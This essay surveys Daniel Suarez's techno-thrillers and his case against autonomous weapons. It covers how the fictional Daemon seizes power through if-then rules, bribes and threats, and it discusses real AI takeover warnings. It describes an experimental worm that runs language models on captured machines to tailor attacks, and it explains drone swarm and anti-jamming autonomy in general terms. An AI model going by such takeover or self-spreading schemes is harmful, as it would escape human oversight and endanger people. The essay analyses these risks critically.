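# Daniel Suarez's fiction and his case against autonomous weapons

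## Suarez's career, his books and their readers

Daniel Suarez (born 1964) is an American novelist and former systems consultant. His thrillers describe software and machines that gain power over people without being conscious or superintelligent. He is part of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, because he wrote a 2012 novel about them, *Kill Decision*, and called for an international ban in a 2013 TED talk.

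### From business software to a self-published novel

Suarez took a degree in English literature at the University of Delaware. According to *About the Author*, the biography on his website, he then spent nearly two decades designing software that large companies needed to operate. His clients included firms in defence, finance and entertainment. He wrote his first novel, *Daemon*, in his spare time. In it, a dying game designer leaves behind a network of programs that start running when his obituary appears online.

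He had finished the manuscript by 2004, Peck wrote in a 2009 review for the technology site Slashdot, but literary agents found it too long and complex. Suarez and his wife published it themselves in late 2006 under their own imprint, Verdugo Press, through a print-on-demand service, which prints a copy only when somebody orders one. The cover named the author as Leinad Zeraus, "Daniel Suarez" spelled backwards. Suarez told Publishers Weekly in 2008 that the reversed name made him easier to find online, because the web had hundreds of Daniel Suarezes but he filled the first ten pages of Google results for Leinad Zeraus.

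The couple aimed their publicity at bloggers and technical experts, and the most useful was Rick Klau, who worked at Google. Klau finished the book on a flight home from holiday and announced across the aisle that he needed to make its author famous. His *Daemon is about to be a bestseller* (2009), the fullest first-hand account of what followed, describes how he reviewed the novel on his blog, passed it round Google and introduced Suarez to anyone who might help. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer with a popular blog, sent readers to it. John Robb, who writes about warfare, introduced Suarez to friends. Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, supplied a line for the publicity calling the novel "a scary look at what can go wrong" as people come to depend on computer networks. Another early advocate repeated the line in *Prepare for the Daemon* (2009).

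A copy also reached Stewart Brand, co-founder of the early online community The WELL and founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Brand wrote to Suarez and to Joi Ito, an internet entrepreneur who later directed the MIT Media Lab. Ito's response helps explain why the book caught on with people who built networks, who already half suspected something like it. In *DAEMON* (2008), a blog post from that February, Ito recalled an old daydream about the text-based online games of the early 1990s. He had pictured a game as a kind of organism whose players served as its hands in the physical world, keeping it alive by paying for its servers, recruiting their friends and improving its code. The daydream had faded when companies took over online gaming. *Daemon* brought it back at a far larger scale, and Ito found it "extremely believable".

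*Wired* magazine ran a feature in April 2008. The journalist needed a copy of the novel quickly and no bookshop in the San Francisco Bay Area had one, so Suarez sent a courier to Klau's house. Sales rose after the article, and publishers began to call. Brand had meanwhile introduced Suarez to Peter Schwartz, a consultant on the 1983 film *WarGames* who knew people at the New York publisher Dutton. Dutton signed Suarez within months and published a hardback under his real name in January 2009. The novel became a *New York Times* bestseller. Walter Parkes, one of the screenwriters of *WarGames*, took an option on the film rights, but the option seems to have lapsed by the end of 2012.

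Talent and luck both helped Suarez's career, and so did a small circle of well-connected people in Californian technology. Several of them appear again below as hosts and endorsers.

### The later novels

Suarez has since published six more novels, all with Dutton, and an eighth book is on the way. The reviews below come from Publishers Weekly's *Books by Daniel Suarez and Complete Book Reviews*. The magazine called *Daemon* a "riveting debut".

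| Year | Novel | Subject | Verdict in Publishers Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | *Freedom™* | The society that grows up around the Daemon | "surpasses its smart, exciting predecessor" |
| 2012 | *Kill Decision* | Drones that kill without a human operator | "legitimate heir to Michael Crichton" |
| 2014 | *Influx* | An agency that suppresses inventions | "terrifying thriller" |
| 2017 | *Change Agent* | Gene-editing cartels in 2045 | "outstanding speculative thriller" |
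| 2019 | *Delta-v* | A private mission to mine an asteroid | "uneven" |
| 2023 | *Critical Mass* | A rescue that requires building industry in space | "dragging and excessively technical" |
| 2027 | *Shadow Zone* | A billionaire's bunker, with an AI and robotic weapons as its guards | Due on 30 March 2027 |

*Influx* won the Prometheus Award in 2015, and *Critical Mass*, the Suarez novel that *Publishers Weekly* liked least, won it in 2024. The Libertarian Futurist Society gives the prize to fiction on libertarian themes, judging ideas as well as craft. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Suarez, Daniel* describes a strong libertarian strain in both space novels, where commercial ventures succeed despite obstructive governments. This is a little at odds with Suarez's public call for governments to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons and enforce it.

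### Daemons, bots and weapons

In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts when a set event occurs. Bookreporter's 2010 review, titled *Daemon*, gives examples of daemons that deliver e-mail, transfer money and monitor power levels. Capitalized, "Daemon" means the fictional system in Suarez's first two novels.

A bot is a program that carries out tasks over a network without a person directing each step. Some bots collect web pages for search engines, and others buy up concert tickets in the first seconds of a sale. Many bots contain no artificial intelligence. The rest have usually had narrow AI, which does particular tasks well but lacks general intelligence. Examples of narrow AI include spam filters and chess engines that can beat any grandmaster but can do nothing else.

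An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter. People usually contrast such weapons with those that have a human in the loop, which cannot fire until a person approves the attack. The crew of an American Reaper drone may sit thousands of miles from the aircraft, but they see the target on a screen, and the missile launches only when they release it.

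The Harpy and the e-mail daemon work the same way. Somebody chooses a condition in advance, and the program acts when that condition arises, without anyone reviewing the particular case. Suarez had spent his working life as a consultant on harmless programs of this kind, so thinking about lethal ones was a small step for him.

### What reviewers made of the books

The most quoted praise for *Daemon* came from Billy O'Brien, Director of Cybersecurity and Communications Policy at the White House under George W. Bush: "Greatest. Techno-thriller. Period." He added that the Daemon was arguably more terrifying than the internet doomsday experts had long feared. Penguin Random House, Dutton's parent company, still advertises the novel with an *Entertainment Weekly* line calling it "so frightening even the government has taken note".

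O'Brien rang Klau in the spring of 2008 to talk about working at Google, since the two had attended the same university. Klau later told him about a novel he ought to read for his job, and O'Brien liked it enough to write a blurb for the jacket. A serving official with relevant expertise therefore found the story credible, which carries some weight, but the blurb was not a government assessment, and there is no sign that it changed any policy.

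Technologists also invited Suarez to speak. He presented *Daemon* at Microsoft Research. In August 2008, five months before the Dutton edition, he lectured at Brand's Long Now Foundation on "bot-mediated reality", his name for a society in which bots decide much of what people can see, get and do. Suarez's *Latest Author News* also lists a public conversation with Ito at the MIT Media Lab, the TED talk in Edinburgh in June 2013 and a seat on the board of Responsible Robotics. But two of these hosts had championed the book from the start, so the invitations are weaker evidence of a wide reputation than the list alone suggests.

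Critics have mostly admired the technical detail and complained about the characters. *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), in which the security company Palo Alto Networks recommends *Daemon* and *Freedom™* to the profession, goes through one break-in from the first novel tool by tool and judges that it could have worked in 2006. The same review calls the love story a little forced. It also complains that the dead designer has foreseen every major response to his program over three years, and that every countermeasure works without a glitch. The reviewer counts this as a quibble, but it is a more serious problem than the love story. It would be forgivable in an ordinary thriller, but readers take this book as a warning, and the whole danger depends on a fixed plan working against opponents who can think.

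Bookreporter recommended *Daemon* but called it "definitely a plot-driven work" and advised readers not to grow fond of its characters, since almost all of them are disposable. Giguère, in *Daemonic Agency in the Techno-Thriller Novels of Daniel Suarez*, takes the two books' ideas about machine intelligence seriously but notes that they indulge in elaborate fight scenes and formula romance. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction found *Kill Decision* "more conventional" than the books before it. Adi Robertson gave *Change Agent* the harshest review, calling it in The Verge a terrible book that would make a great movie.

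Scholars have continued to write about Suarez's fiction since it left the bestseller lists. *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), an article in the journal *Humanities*, interprets the Daemon as infrastructure that reorganises how people live and work, and rejects the idea that it is simply malevolent code. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction had described the same plot as a programmer's long-planned revenge on the human race. Readers who disagree this much about the plot are unlikely to draw the same warning from the novel.

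### Influence, endorsement and prediction

It is easy to find people in technology who love these books and hard to find anyone who did something different because of them.

The clearest case is the DarkNet contest, a game at the large annual hacker convention DEF CON, whose organisers state that Suarez's novels inspired it. In the books, the Darknet is the community of people who work with the Daemon. The organisers borrowed the name and the idea of a community with a mission, and they aim to get people learning new technology together. Their statement appears in nearly identical wording in Iowa State University's *DEFCON 25 Darknet Challenge*, Darknet-NG's contest page and Southern California Linux Expo's *Darknet Industries*, so the three count as one testimony.

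A much larger claim is that Suarez's fiction influenced Ethereum, the blockchain platform that Vitalik Buterin co-founded. Ethereum lets people run decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which use rules written in software to manage shared money and decisions. The programme notes in Podchaser's *Daemon, DAO's and Cislunar Exploration with Daniel Suarez* (2021) list a discussion of how the two novels inspired aspects of Ethereum's formation. In 2022 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz recommended *Daemon* on Twitter as a novel that "partly inspired" Buterin's ideas about DAOs, in a post preserved by Upcarta. The programme notes don't name a founder, and neither source quotes Buterin.

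Buterin's own writing is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm it. In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013), he imagined a corporation that exists only as software spread over thousands of servers. It holds its own money in Bitcoin, determines facts about the world by having its members vote, and pays people for whatever it cannot do alone. He summed up the idea as "software directing humans", which would also describe *Daemon*. But he doesn't mention the novel or its author in the essay, and he draws his examples from Bitcoin. In January 2026 he repeated that DAOs had "heavily inspired" Ethereum, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. That establishes the link from DAOs to Ethereum, but the link from Suarez to DAOs still rests on other people's accounts. Buterin may well have read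 the book, as many programmers his age had.

None of this evidence includes a named founder, engineer or military officer who credits the novels with changing a product or a decision. There is almost no evidence of influence on weapons policy in particular.

Endorsements are plentiful by comparison. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, called *Kill Decision* a plausible account of how and why "the real 'skynet' might be created", a reference to the hostile military computer in the *Terminator* films. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, recommended *Daemon* in March 2023 as "weirdly timely". Daniel Suarez's website also lists endorsements from a former chief information officer of Gap and the editor of a hacking magazine. These readers all recommend the books but don't report acting on them.

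Suarez's own biography credits *Daemon* with anticipating cryptocurrencies, augmented reality, autonomous vehicles and social media manipulation by AI. Metavert's *Daemon (Daniel Suarez)* credits him with spotting the pattern of the 2020s, that AI "doesn't need to be smarter than humans to transform civilization". In the blog post *Daemon* (2026), a blogger who reread the novels estimated that about 90 percent of the first one has come true.

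No list of predictions supports that figure, and Suarez's early publicity suggests he was describing existing technology more than predicting. His speaker's biography for a talk at Microsoft had him declaring that all the technology in the book was accurate and "in current use", and he told Publishers Weekly much the same in 2008. A driverless car from Stanford had won a 132-mile desert race in October 2005, a year before *Daemon* appeared, and the directional loudspeakers on the blogger's list were on sale while Suarez was writing. The blogger's best parallel is RentAHuman.ai, a site launched in January 2026 on which AI agents hire people for physical errands, much as the Daemon does. More than 40,000 people signed up within days.

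The blogger's remaining 10 percent includes the plot itself, in which a single coherent system serves one designer's purpose in every action and people build a better society around it. Most of the equipment in *Daemon* now exists, and some of it existed before the book was published, but no program has used it to take charge of anything on the scale that Suarez imagined.

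## How narrow software gains power in Daemon and Freedom™

### The argument of the 2008 talk

On 8 August 2008, at a theatre in San Francisco, Suarez explained bot-mediated reality without the help of a plot. The Long Now Foundation's online text of the talk is a summary by the forecaster Paul Saffo, *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon: Bot-Mediated Reality"* (2008), so the phrasing is Saffo's even where the ideas are Suarez's. It waves away robots like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and argues that a takeover by much duller software has already begun. The argument has five steps:

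1. Bots save work, so businesses keep adding them. Criminals do too.
2. Bots come to make decisions about people. One calculates the credit score that settles a mortgage application, and another reads number plates on a toll road and reports drivers with unpaid fines.
3. Few people understand these programs or control them.
4. A small group can therefore run society while everybody else loses the power to decide anything important.
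5. Control can also lapse altogether. If the only person who knows the password to a company's bot dies, the bot carries on with nobody in charge.

None of this requires clever software. Saffo's summary compares bots to parasites, which can be dangerous without being smart.

The first two steps were plainly true in 2008. Jonathan Stray's blog post *Weak AI Will Win* (2008), written the day after the talk, explains how the third happens without anybody planning it. A programmer at a bank makes a script slightly more efficient because doing so is profitable, thousands of others do the same, and soon there are too many programs for any one person to understand how they might interact.

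The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A lender, a telephone company and a toll authority each employ a few people who understand their own bots, but these people have different interests and couldn't run a country together unless something connected their systems. Suarez described that connection in Techland's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, when *Freedom™* came out. As a consultant, he had watched his clients connect and unify everything into a "vast monoculture", which worried him. He argued that efficient systems need fewer people to run them, and that this "goes counter to democracy". His argument is more convincing about companies than about states, since voters can regulate a credit bureau without working there.

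The fifth step also needs help. An abandoned program usually stops soon, because nobody pays for its servers or repairs it when something it depends on changes. To outlive its owner, a program would need money and people, and much of *Daemon* is about how it might get them.

The talk also included a forecast that bots would be the majority of the internet's users by 2010. Users are hard to count, since one program can pass for thousands of visitors and one person can run dozens of programs, so companies measure traffic instead. The security company Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at 51 percent of all web traffic in 2024 and more than 53 percent in 2025. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported in June 2026 that bots made 57.5 percent of requests for web content. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) describes this as the first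 time machines had made most of the requests.

By Cloudflare's count, the forecast was about sixteen years early. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru, in *Впервые в истории Интернета трафика от ботов стало больше, чем от людей* (2026), adds that the count covers requests, not time spent online, and that people still watch more video, scroll through more social media and play more games. Suarez may have put the forecast more loosely than the summary does. Stray wrote only that people expected machine-to-machine traffic to overtake human traffic "in the next few years". Neither requests nor time online measures power, since a bot that turns down a single mortgage matters more than one that fetches a million pages to compare prices.

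Suarez's remedy was a second internet with democratic values built into its code. It would begin as an encrypted network that only verified humans could enter. Augmented-reality tools, which lay digital information over what a person sees, would help them spot bots in the physical world, and a few tame bots would assist them. Stray added that any bot on the network would have to be open source and properly vetted. He liked the idea but doubted it would work. Inspectors can check each program, but nobody can predict how all of them will behave together. People would also hand decisions to software on the new network, as they had on the old one, because it makes them more powerful.

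Another difficulty is that somebody has to decide who counts as a verified human, which gives them a great deal of power if everyone needs the network. In the novels, the Daemon decides who gets in.

### What the Daemon does

Matthew Sobol, a designer and chief technology officer of a games company, dies of brain cancer, and his obituary sets off the plot. The program that watches for news of his death does little more than activate what Suarez, speaking to Publishers Weekly, called "a much larger network of programs".

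The Daemon first kills two programmers because they had worked on parts of it without knowing what it was for. Automated defences at Sobol's estate then kill dozens of police officers and federal agents. Meanwhile, tens of millions of dollars, including money Sobol borrowed in his last months, move from his accounts to foreign banks to fund the Daemon. Kevin Carson (2010), a political theorist who reviewed both novels for the P2P Foundation, quotes the conclusion of Natalie Philips, a government cryptographer in the story, that the Daemon is "answerable to no one and has no fear of punishment."

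The Daemon then buys itself time by framing Pete Sebeck, the detective on the case, as the author of an elaborate hoax. Officials eventually learn that he is innocent. They go ahead with his execution anyway and keep up the hoax story, partly to protect the companies that the Daemon has infected. (Sebeck survives, because the Daemon has arranged to fake his death.)

The Daemon recruits through Sobol's games. Hidden levels test players for skill and certain character traits, and the early recruits are mostly angry misfits. One of them, an identity thief named Brian Gragg, becomes its most powerful operative under the name Loki. The Daemon also recruits outside the games, enlisting a convict it gets out of prison and a television reporter who has just lost her job. Recruits staff its workshops, where machinists turn cars and motorcycles into driverless weapons.

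The Daemon controls companies through something like a protection racket. In a recorded video, Sobol tells executives that his software already runs their computers and that business will continue as before, or perhaps improve. If a company contacts the authorities, the Daemon will destroy its data, and obedient competitors will take its customers. Years of redundancies have left many employees with a grudge, and they help the Daemon from inside.

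In *Understanding the Daemon* (2011), an interview for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Frank Rieger put to Suarez the objection that nobody could write software so complex and so accurate. Suarez answered that the Daemon is essentially "a logic tree", a branching set of if-then rules. Its three initial goals are to infect corporate networks, attract followers, and manage what those followers do. For each task, it offers a reward or makes a threat. It then scans several public news feeds to check whether somebody has done the job, without understanding the events it tracks.

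The Daemon has thousands of spammers murdered around the world, which cuts spam by 80 percent. It can do this with a list of names, a reward and a rule that releases the next instruction once the news reports a death. The killers do the planning, so the program doesn't have to find its way around a building or cope with surprises. Journalists unknowingly confirm the deaths by reporting them. People supply all the intelligence in the scheme, and most of them see only their own part of it.

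The followers also partly answer the complaint that a dead man's fixed plan keeps beating opponents who can think, because members issue their own tasks and extend the rules as they gain rank. Suarez told Rieger that by the time there are millions of members, the system is no longer the one Sobol designed. But this doesn't explain how the Daemon wins in the early months, when it has few followers.

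The weakest technical step is the Daemon's reading of the news. Software of 2006 could search for a name in an obituary, but it would have had far more trouble working out from press reports whether a complicated task had succeeded, because reports are vague, late and sometimes contradictory. Suarez conceded to Rieger that a real Daemon would make all sorts of errors. He had written scenes in which it broke down or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop, but cut them because they got in the way of the story. His defence was that the Daemon has no central core, so a failure in one part would not bring down the rest. That works well for accidental faults but poorly for deliberate deception, because every copy of the program reads the same news and one planted story could mislead them all at once. The government was prepared to maintain a false story about Sebeck, so it could surely have planted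 others to deceive the Daemon.

### The society in Freedom™

In the second novel, the violence turns out to have been a diversion. Sobol's main purpose was to build the Darknet, a network for the Daemon's recruits, and use it to create a society that could survive the collapse of global capitalism he expected. Millions of ordinary people now join the Darknet.

Members wear glasses that overlay digital information on the physical world. A label floating above each person shows other members that person's reputation score and rank on a scale of two hundred levels, as in an online role-playing game. People rise by completing tasks, and rank determines which powers and equipment they can use. The Daemon no longer needs to judge whether things are going well, because it can rely on members' votes for and against each other.

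Local communities called holons grow up around this network. In the Greeley, Iowa, holon, small workshops make electronics and precision parts from downloaded plans, and nearby farms supply food and raw materials. One farmer raises cattle on prairie grass and gets electricity from two wind turbines. These chapters are close to Suarez's own politics. He complained to Techland that his dustbins came from 8,000 miles away. He said he wanted regions that could look after themselves, so that one failure could not bring down everything and people would not have to answer to a distant power.

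Software does much of the governing, setting tasks, recording votes and granting privileges without an official or a court in between. When Hank Fossen, another Iowa farmer, faces a ruinous lawsuit from a seed company, his daughter promises that it will go away because the family now has "level 4 legal protection". The company deserves to lose, but under this system a person's legal protection depends on their level in a game.

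According to Carson, the leaders of the old order fight back, hoping to capture the Daemon and use it to restore their hold on the financial system, backed by surveillance and drones. They fail because Sobol had planted false weaknesses in the code as a trap. Their plan was still reasonable, because software that enforces one man's rules on thousands of companies would enforce someone else's just as well.

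### Reform or tyranny

Suarez wanted readers to change their minds about the villain between the books. He told Techland that they would start with "a horrible, scary villain" and then wonder whether other villains, and not this one, were leading the world to disaster.

Carson changed his view. He describes the Daemon as a brutal but temporary midwife for a society that comes to exist for its own purposes, and calls the slaughter of the spammers one of the more gratifying episodes. Giguère is also sympathetic, and thinks the Daemon's only objective is to give humanity some leverage against those with an interest in preserving global capitalism. He quotes Loki telling Philips that members do not obey like automatons, and that the Darknet "is just a reflection of the people in it". Loki is not an impartial witness, since he is a mass murderer whom the Daemon has made very powerful. The Encyclopedia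 of Science Fiction describes the plot as a dead man's revenge and stresses that the system treats people as disposable.

It matters whether the people under the Daemon have agreed to it. The companies obey under threat, and Sebeck never volunteered. The gamers chose to join, but nobody told them at the start what they were joining. The residents of Greeley have the best claim to have consented, because they can see what the network offers and they like it, although they sign up while fuel prices and unemployment are soaring. People may be able to leave quietly, but they can't oppose the system, since Suarez told Rieger that it "will kill you if you try to wreck the system".

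Members can change a good deal from within by creating tasks and deciding who gains power. When Loki massacres civilians near the end of *Freedom™*, thousands of them mark him down, and he quickly falls from level 56 to level 10, losing much of his power. The same mechanism could ruin someone who was merely unpopular, without a hearing or an appeal.

The members never get to vote on the Daemon itself. Sobol's digital likeness sends Sebeck on a quest to "justify the freedom of humanity", and Sebeck ends it by deciding that the Daemon is no threat. So one man, picked by the dead Sobol, makes the choice for everyone. This is consistent with Sobol's belief, as Giguère explains it, that citizens lack the will and insight to bring about change themselves. Sobol excuses the killing by claiming that billions would otherwise have died when capitalism collapsed, but nobody else had a chance to dispute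 that forecast.

Suarez told Techland that he objects to "unanswerable concentrations of power", whether governments, companies or religious leaders hold them. Sobol fails that standard because he is dead, so nobody can vote him out, sue him or arrest him. The holons do better, and the second novel shows persuasively why people might want to live in one, but it doesn't show that they needed Sobol's murders to create the holons. Suarez seems to have had doubts too. He had once taken a class on utopias and dystopias, and he warned that the first can quickly turn into the second. When readers asked whether he really wanted them to build what the novels describe, he told them to slow down.

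### Suarez on AI in 2026

Suarez gave two interviews to the podcast network TWiT in November 2026. The second, recorded on 18 November, is covered more fully, in the article *What Makes Human Intelligence Unique in the Age of AI?* (2026). TWiT labels the article as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so it is a fair guide to his opinions but not a reliable record of his wording.

According to the article, he thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict likely sequences of words without any awareness of the world outside text. They can imitate intelligent conversation but do not understand it. They also lack the creativity to connect distant fields, as people did when they combined a telephone and a computer into the smartphone. He expects them to do best in narrow areas, such as helping lawyers and insurers with large sets of documents. He doubts they can redesign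 themselves without outside help, and he regards predictions of an imminent AI takeover as mostly marketing.

The doubt about creativity was already hard to defend. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, a gold-medal score. The problems were new and the models had to find their own proofs, though this was not discovery because the setters already had solutions. Suarez could reply that mathematics is the sort of well-defined area where he expects AI to do well, but that would mean a narrow area can include work that takes invention.

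AI agents are also spreading well beyond specialist work. Ferra.ru lists some of the errands behind Cloudflare's figures, such as comparing prices, checking flight times and helping place orders. By November, United Airlines was blocking AI agents from booking flights, according to a news item on the episode page for Suarez's interview, TWiT's *I Like Money Bro* (2026). Booking a flight doesn't require great intelligence, but an agent that can do it and then do something quite different is hard to describe as narrow AI.

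He is literally right about self-improvement, since a model in ordinary use does not rebuild itself. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so more of the outside help that improves models comes from other AI. Whether models understand anything is harder to settle, because the article ties understanding to conscious experience, which no proof or completed task can test for.

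The same episode covered an OpenAI board member's warning that a takeover could be months away. A company may well profit from making its products sound powerful, but marketing is a weaker explanation when researchers resign from these companies to give similar warnings. Their forecasts may still be wrong, but somebody has to answer them on their merits.

Suarez's older claim that mindless software can be dangerous holds whichever way these arguments go. The Daemon cannot understand or create anything, or redesign itself, yet it takes over much of the world using rules, money and frightened people. His scepticism in 2026 is therefore a little odd, because if a program can take power without understanding, the lack of understanding in today's models is no reason to dismiss a takeover. He could still hold that the danger lies in whoever controls the machines. TWiT's description of his other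 interview, *Writing the Near Future* (2026), suggests this view, as its listed topics include locally run AI models and the risks of concentrating power in a few centralised technologies.

If Suarez has underrated language models, his original warning becomes more serious, because better software would fix the weakest parts of Sobol's design. A language model can make far more sense of a news report than any program could in 2006. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an experimental worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, built by researchers from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. The worm uses the machines it captures to run freely available language models. These models work out a separate attack for each new target, whereas Sobol had to anticipate every situation before he died.

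## Anonymous war in Kill Decision and the 2013 TED talk

The Daemon killed some victims with automated defences and driverless vehicles, but it left many others to its human followers. The drones in *Kill Decision* find and kill people on their own. The novel opens at Karbala, in Iraq, where a drone fires missiles into a crowd of Shia pilgrims and then blows itself up. The wreckage has American markings. Washington denies responsibility, but Publishers Weekly's *Kill Decision* (2012) notes that the Arab world does not believe it. Meanwhile, according to Mal Warwick on Books, drones are killing people across the United States, apparently at random.

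Odin, the leader of a secret special-operations team, and Linda McKinney, a biologist who studies weaver ants in Tanzania, try to find out who is sending the drones. Somebody has stolen McKinney's computer model of the ants and built it into them. The culprits turn out to be American arms-industry insiders who have invented an autonomous weapon and need customers. According to Scientific American's *NeuroSCIence in FIction*, they attack civilians and plant false clues so that countries already on bad terms will blame each other and all demand autonomous air forces. In Karachi, Odin's team finds a warehouse full of crashed American drones under repair. Odin decides it is a sham meant to implicate Pakistan in the Karbala attack.

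Suarez uses the term "anonymous war" for attacks by machines that nobody can trace to their sender. His villains also make the attacks appear to come from someone else. This is more dangerous, because a government that might hesitate without a suspect may retaliate against the wrong one.

### Weaver ants as a weapon design

In robotics, a swarm is a large number of machines that coordinate by local rules, with no central controller. "Kill Decision" (2019), a roboticist's post on the blog Robotics Through Science Fiction, recommends Suarez's novel as an accurate introduction to the subject and explains stigmergy, the method McKinney's ants use. Each animal leaves a mark in its surroundings, and others react to it. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail. Ants that follow the trail add more scent until the food is gone, and then the scent fades.

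McKinney examines a wrecked drone in an excerpt that Suarez (2013), in *These stupid little bots outperformed any system I've ever seen*, published on TED's website. It is a small quadcopter carrying four crude single-shot guns. She works out that it probably behaves like this:

1. Sensors on its antennas pick up chemicals in human breath, and it flies towards wherever they are stronger.
2. When it finds somebody it attacks, and sprays scent from four capsules. Different mixtures carry different messages.
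3. Other drones turn towards the scent and spray more of it when they arrive, which attracts still more drones.
4. Drones that touch antennas can also pass data directly.

No drone needs a plan or a count of the others, and none is in charge, so shooting one down makes little difference. The drones send no radio signals, so nobody can jam them, detect the swarm early by listening for radio traffic, or trace a signal back to whoever launched it. The circuit boards, batteries and optical sensors are ordinary commercial parts, and Odin thinks almost any contract factory could make the drones by the thousand.

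Scent is a bad choice for aircraft, though. Ants walk on surfaces, where a trail stays put, but a quadcopter's own rotors would scatter it. Anyone who copies the scent can also give the swarm orders. Near the end, the heroes exploit this by spraying themselves with a friendly scent so they can move among the drones on a container ship. When it runs out, Odin lures the drones away with a canister of the attack scent. Sobol's Daemon had a similar weakness, since a planted news story could have fooled it. Kirkus Reviews called the book "eerily unsettling, if not quite plausible", which seems a fair judgment of the ant-like swarm. But the case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on scent, since a drone with a camera and no radio would be just as hard to jam.

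### Why armies might hand over the decision

Suarez made that case without the ants in his talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, at the TEDGlobal conference in Edinburgh in June 2013 (Suarez, 2013). He used "lethal autonomy" to mean a machine's capacity to decide by itself to kill a person. According to Amara's transcript, he began with two automatic sniper stations on the border between North and South Korea. Either could find a person and open fire without human help, and a human remained in the loop only because somebody had chosen to include one.

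Suarez named three pressures that would make armies adopt autonomous weapons. Drones produce more video than people can watch, enemies can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a weapon without an operator is easier to disown. He thought the last pressure was the most powerful.

### Too much video

Suarez told the audience that the American drone fleet produced 71 hours of video in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011. The 2004 figure cannot be right, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a single Predator squadron flew 20,000 hours that year. The 2011 figure is close but slightly low. Media Confidential's *Military Turns to ESPN to Help Analyze Drone Footage* (2012), repeating a *USA Today* story, gives 327,384 hours, up from 4,806 in 2001. By that count, video grew about 68-fold in a decade, while Suarez's numbers imply a rise of more than 4,000-fold in seven years.

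He also said that 300,000 hours of video was more than humans could review. At 2,000 working hours a year, 150 analysts could watch all of it once in a year. The Air Force used far more analysts. RAND's *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a study the Air Force commissioned, counts 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock drone patrol, because the official crew has seven members and must cover every hour of the year. With seven people per feed, the total rises from 150 to 1,050, which is still manageable for an air force. RAND also states that analysts were required to watch everything.

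He forecast that new sensors called Gorgon Stare and ARGUS would put up to 65 independent cameras on each drone. If every drone had them, the same flying hours would yield 19.5 million hours of video and need 9,750 analysts, even with only one watching each feed. RAND attributes the 65 views to ARGUS alone and gives Gorgon Stare about ten. It calculated that full crews for all the feeds expected by 2015 could require 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND called this a "scare number", and the smaller crews in use would have roughly halved it. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR* (2013), the general in charge of Air Force surveillance until August 2013 put the need at over 100,000 analysts, when he had 6,000.

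Giving each analyst more screens is a poor solution. RAND describes British experiments from the 1970s in which people watched staged prison footage for suspicious behaviour. They caught every incident with one screen, about 84 percent with four or nine, and at most 64 percent with sixteen.

So the Air Force had good reason to let software do more of the watching, but that isn't a reason to let it do the shooting. Most surveillance footage shows nobody being attacked, and a program can flag the interesting minute in a thousand hours and leave the decision to a person. Suarez himself predicted that drones would soon "tell humans what to look at". Software that directs people's attention would in effect make the decision to kill only if people started approving whatever it showed them. That can happen when there are many targets and little time, but the amount of video alone doesn't cause it.

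### Jamming and spoofing

Suarez's second pressure treats two kinds of attack as one. Jamming blocks the radio link between drone and operator with noise. Spoofing sends counterfeit satellite-navigation signals so that the drone miscalculates its position. More autonomy helps a drone that has lost its link, but it helps a drone with false coordinates only if the drone has another way to find its position.

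His example was the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011. He presented its capture as a case of GPS spoofing. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the aircraft's links to force it onto autopilot, then faked its GPS signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. But American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence has settled the matter. Even if the engineer was right, the case is awkward for Suarez, because the Iranians would have caught the drone by making it rely on its own automatic systems.

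Ukraine provides much better evidence. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says he could not have done it without AI guidance. The newsletter Trench Art reports that such guidance spread widely on short-range explosive drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. Russian jamming had failed to keep up, according to a July 2026 commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS. Spoofing needed a separate remedy, so some Ukrainian drones navigate without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, as described in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

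Suarez was right that jamming would push armies towards autonomy, though it is less clear how far it has pushed them. Usually a pilot picks the target and the drone flies the last stretch alone, which is closer to a guided missile than to McKinney's ants. But Ukraine's defence ministry also describes software that recognises military equipment in live video. Once a drone can both recognise a tank and steer into it, removing the pilot's choice is a fairly small change.

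A human pilot can also keep control of a drone despite jamming. Both armies fly drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them, and radio jammers cannot affect the signal inside it. The fibre can snag and limits the drone's range, so the pressure to make drones autonomous is greatest for long flights.

### Who sent it?

Suarez expected factories to copy successful drones and sell them on the grey market, which would make it hard to tell from the wreckage who had launched an attack. In an interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2012), he said that even capturing a drone intact would hardly help. Chinese parts, for example, would not show that China was responsible, because products everywhere contain them. Weak states, criminals and companies could then attack a strong country without fear of retaliation.

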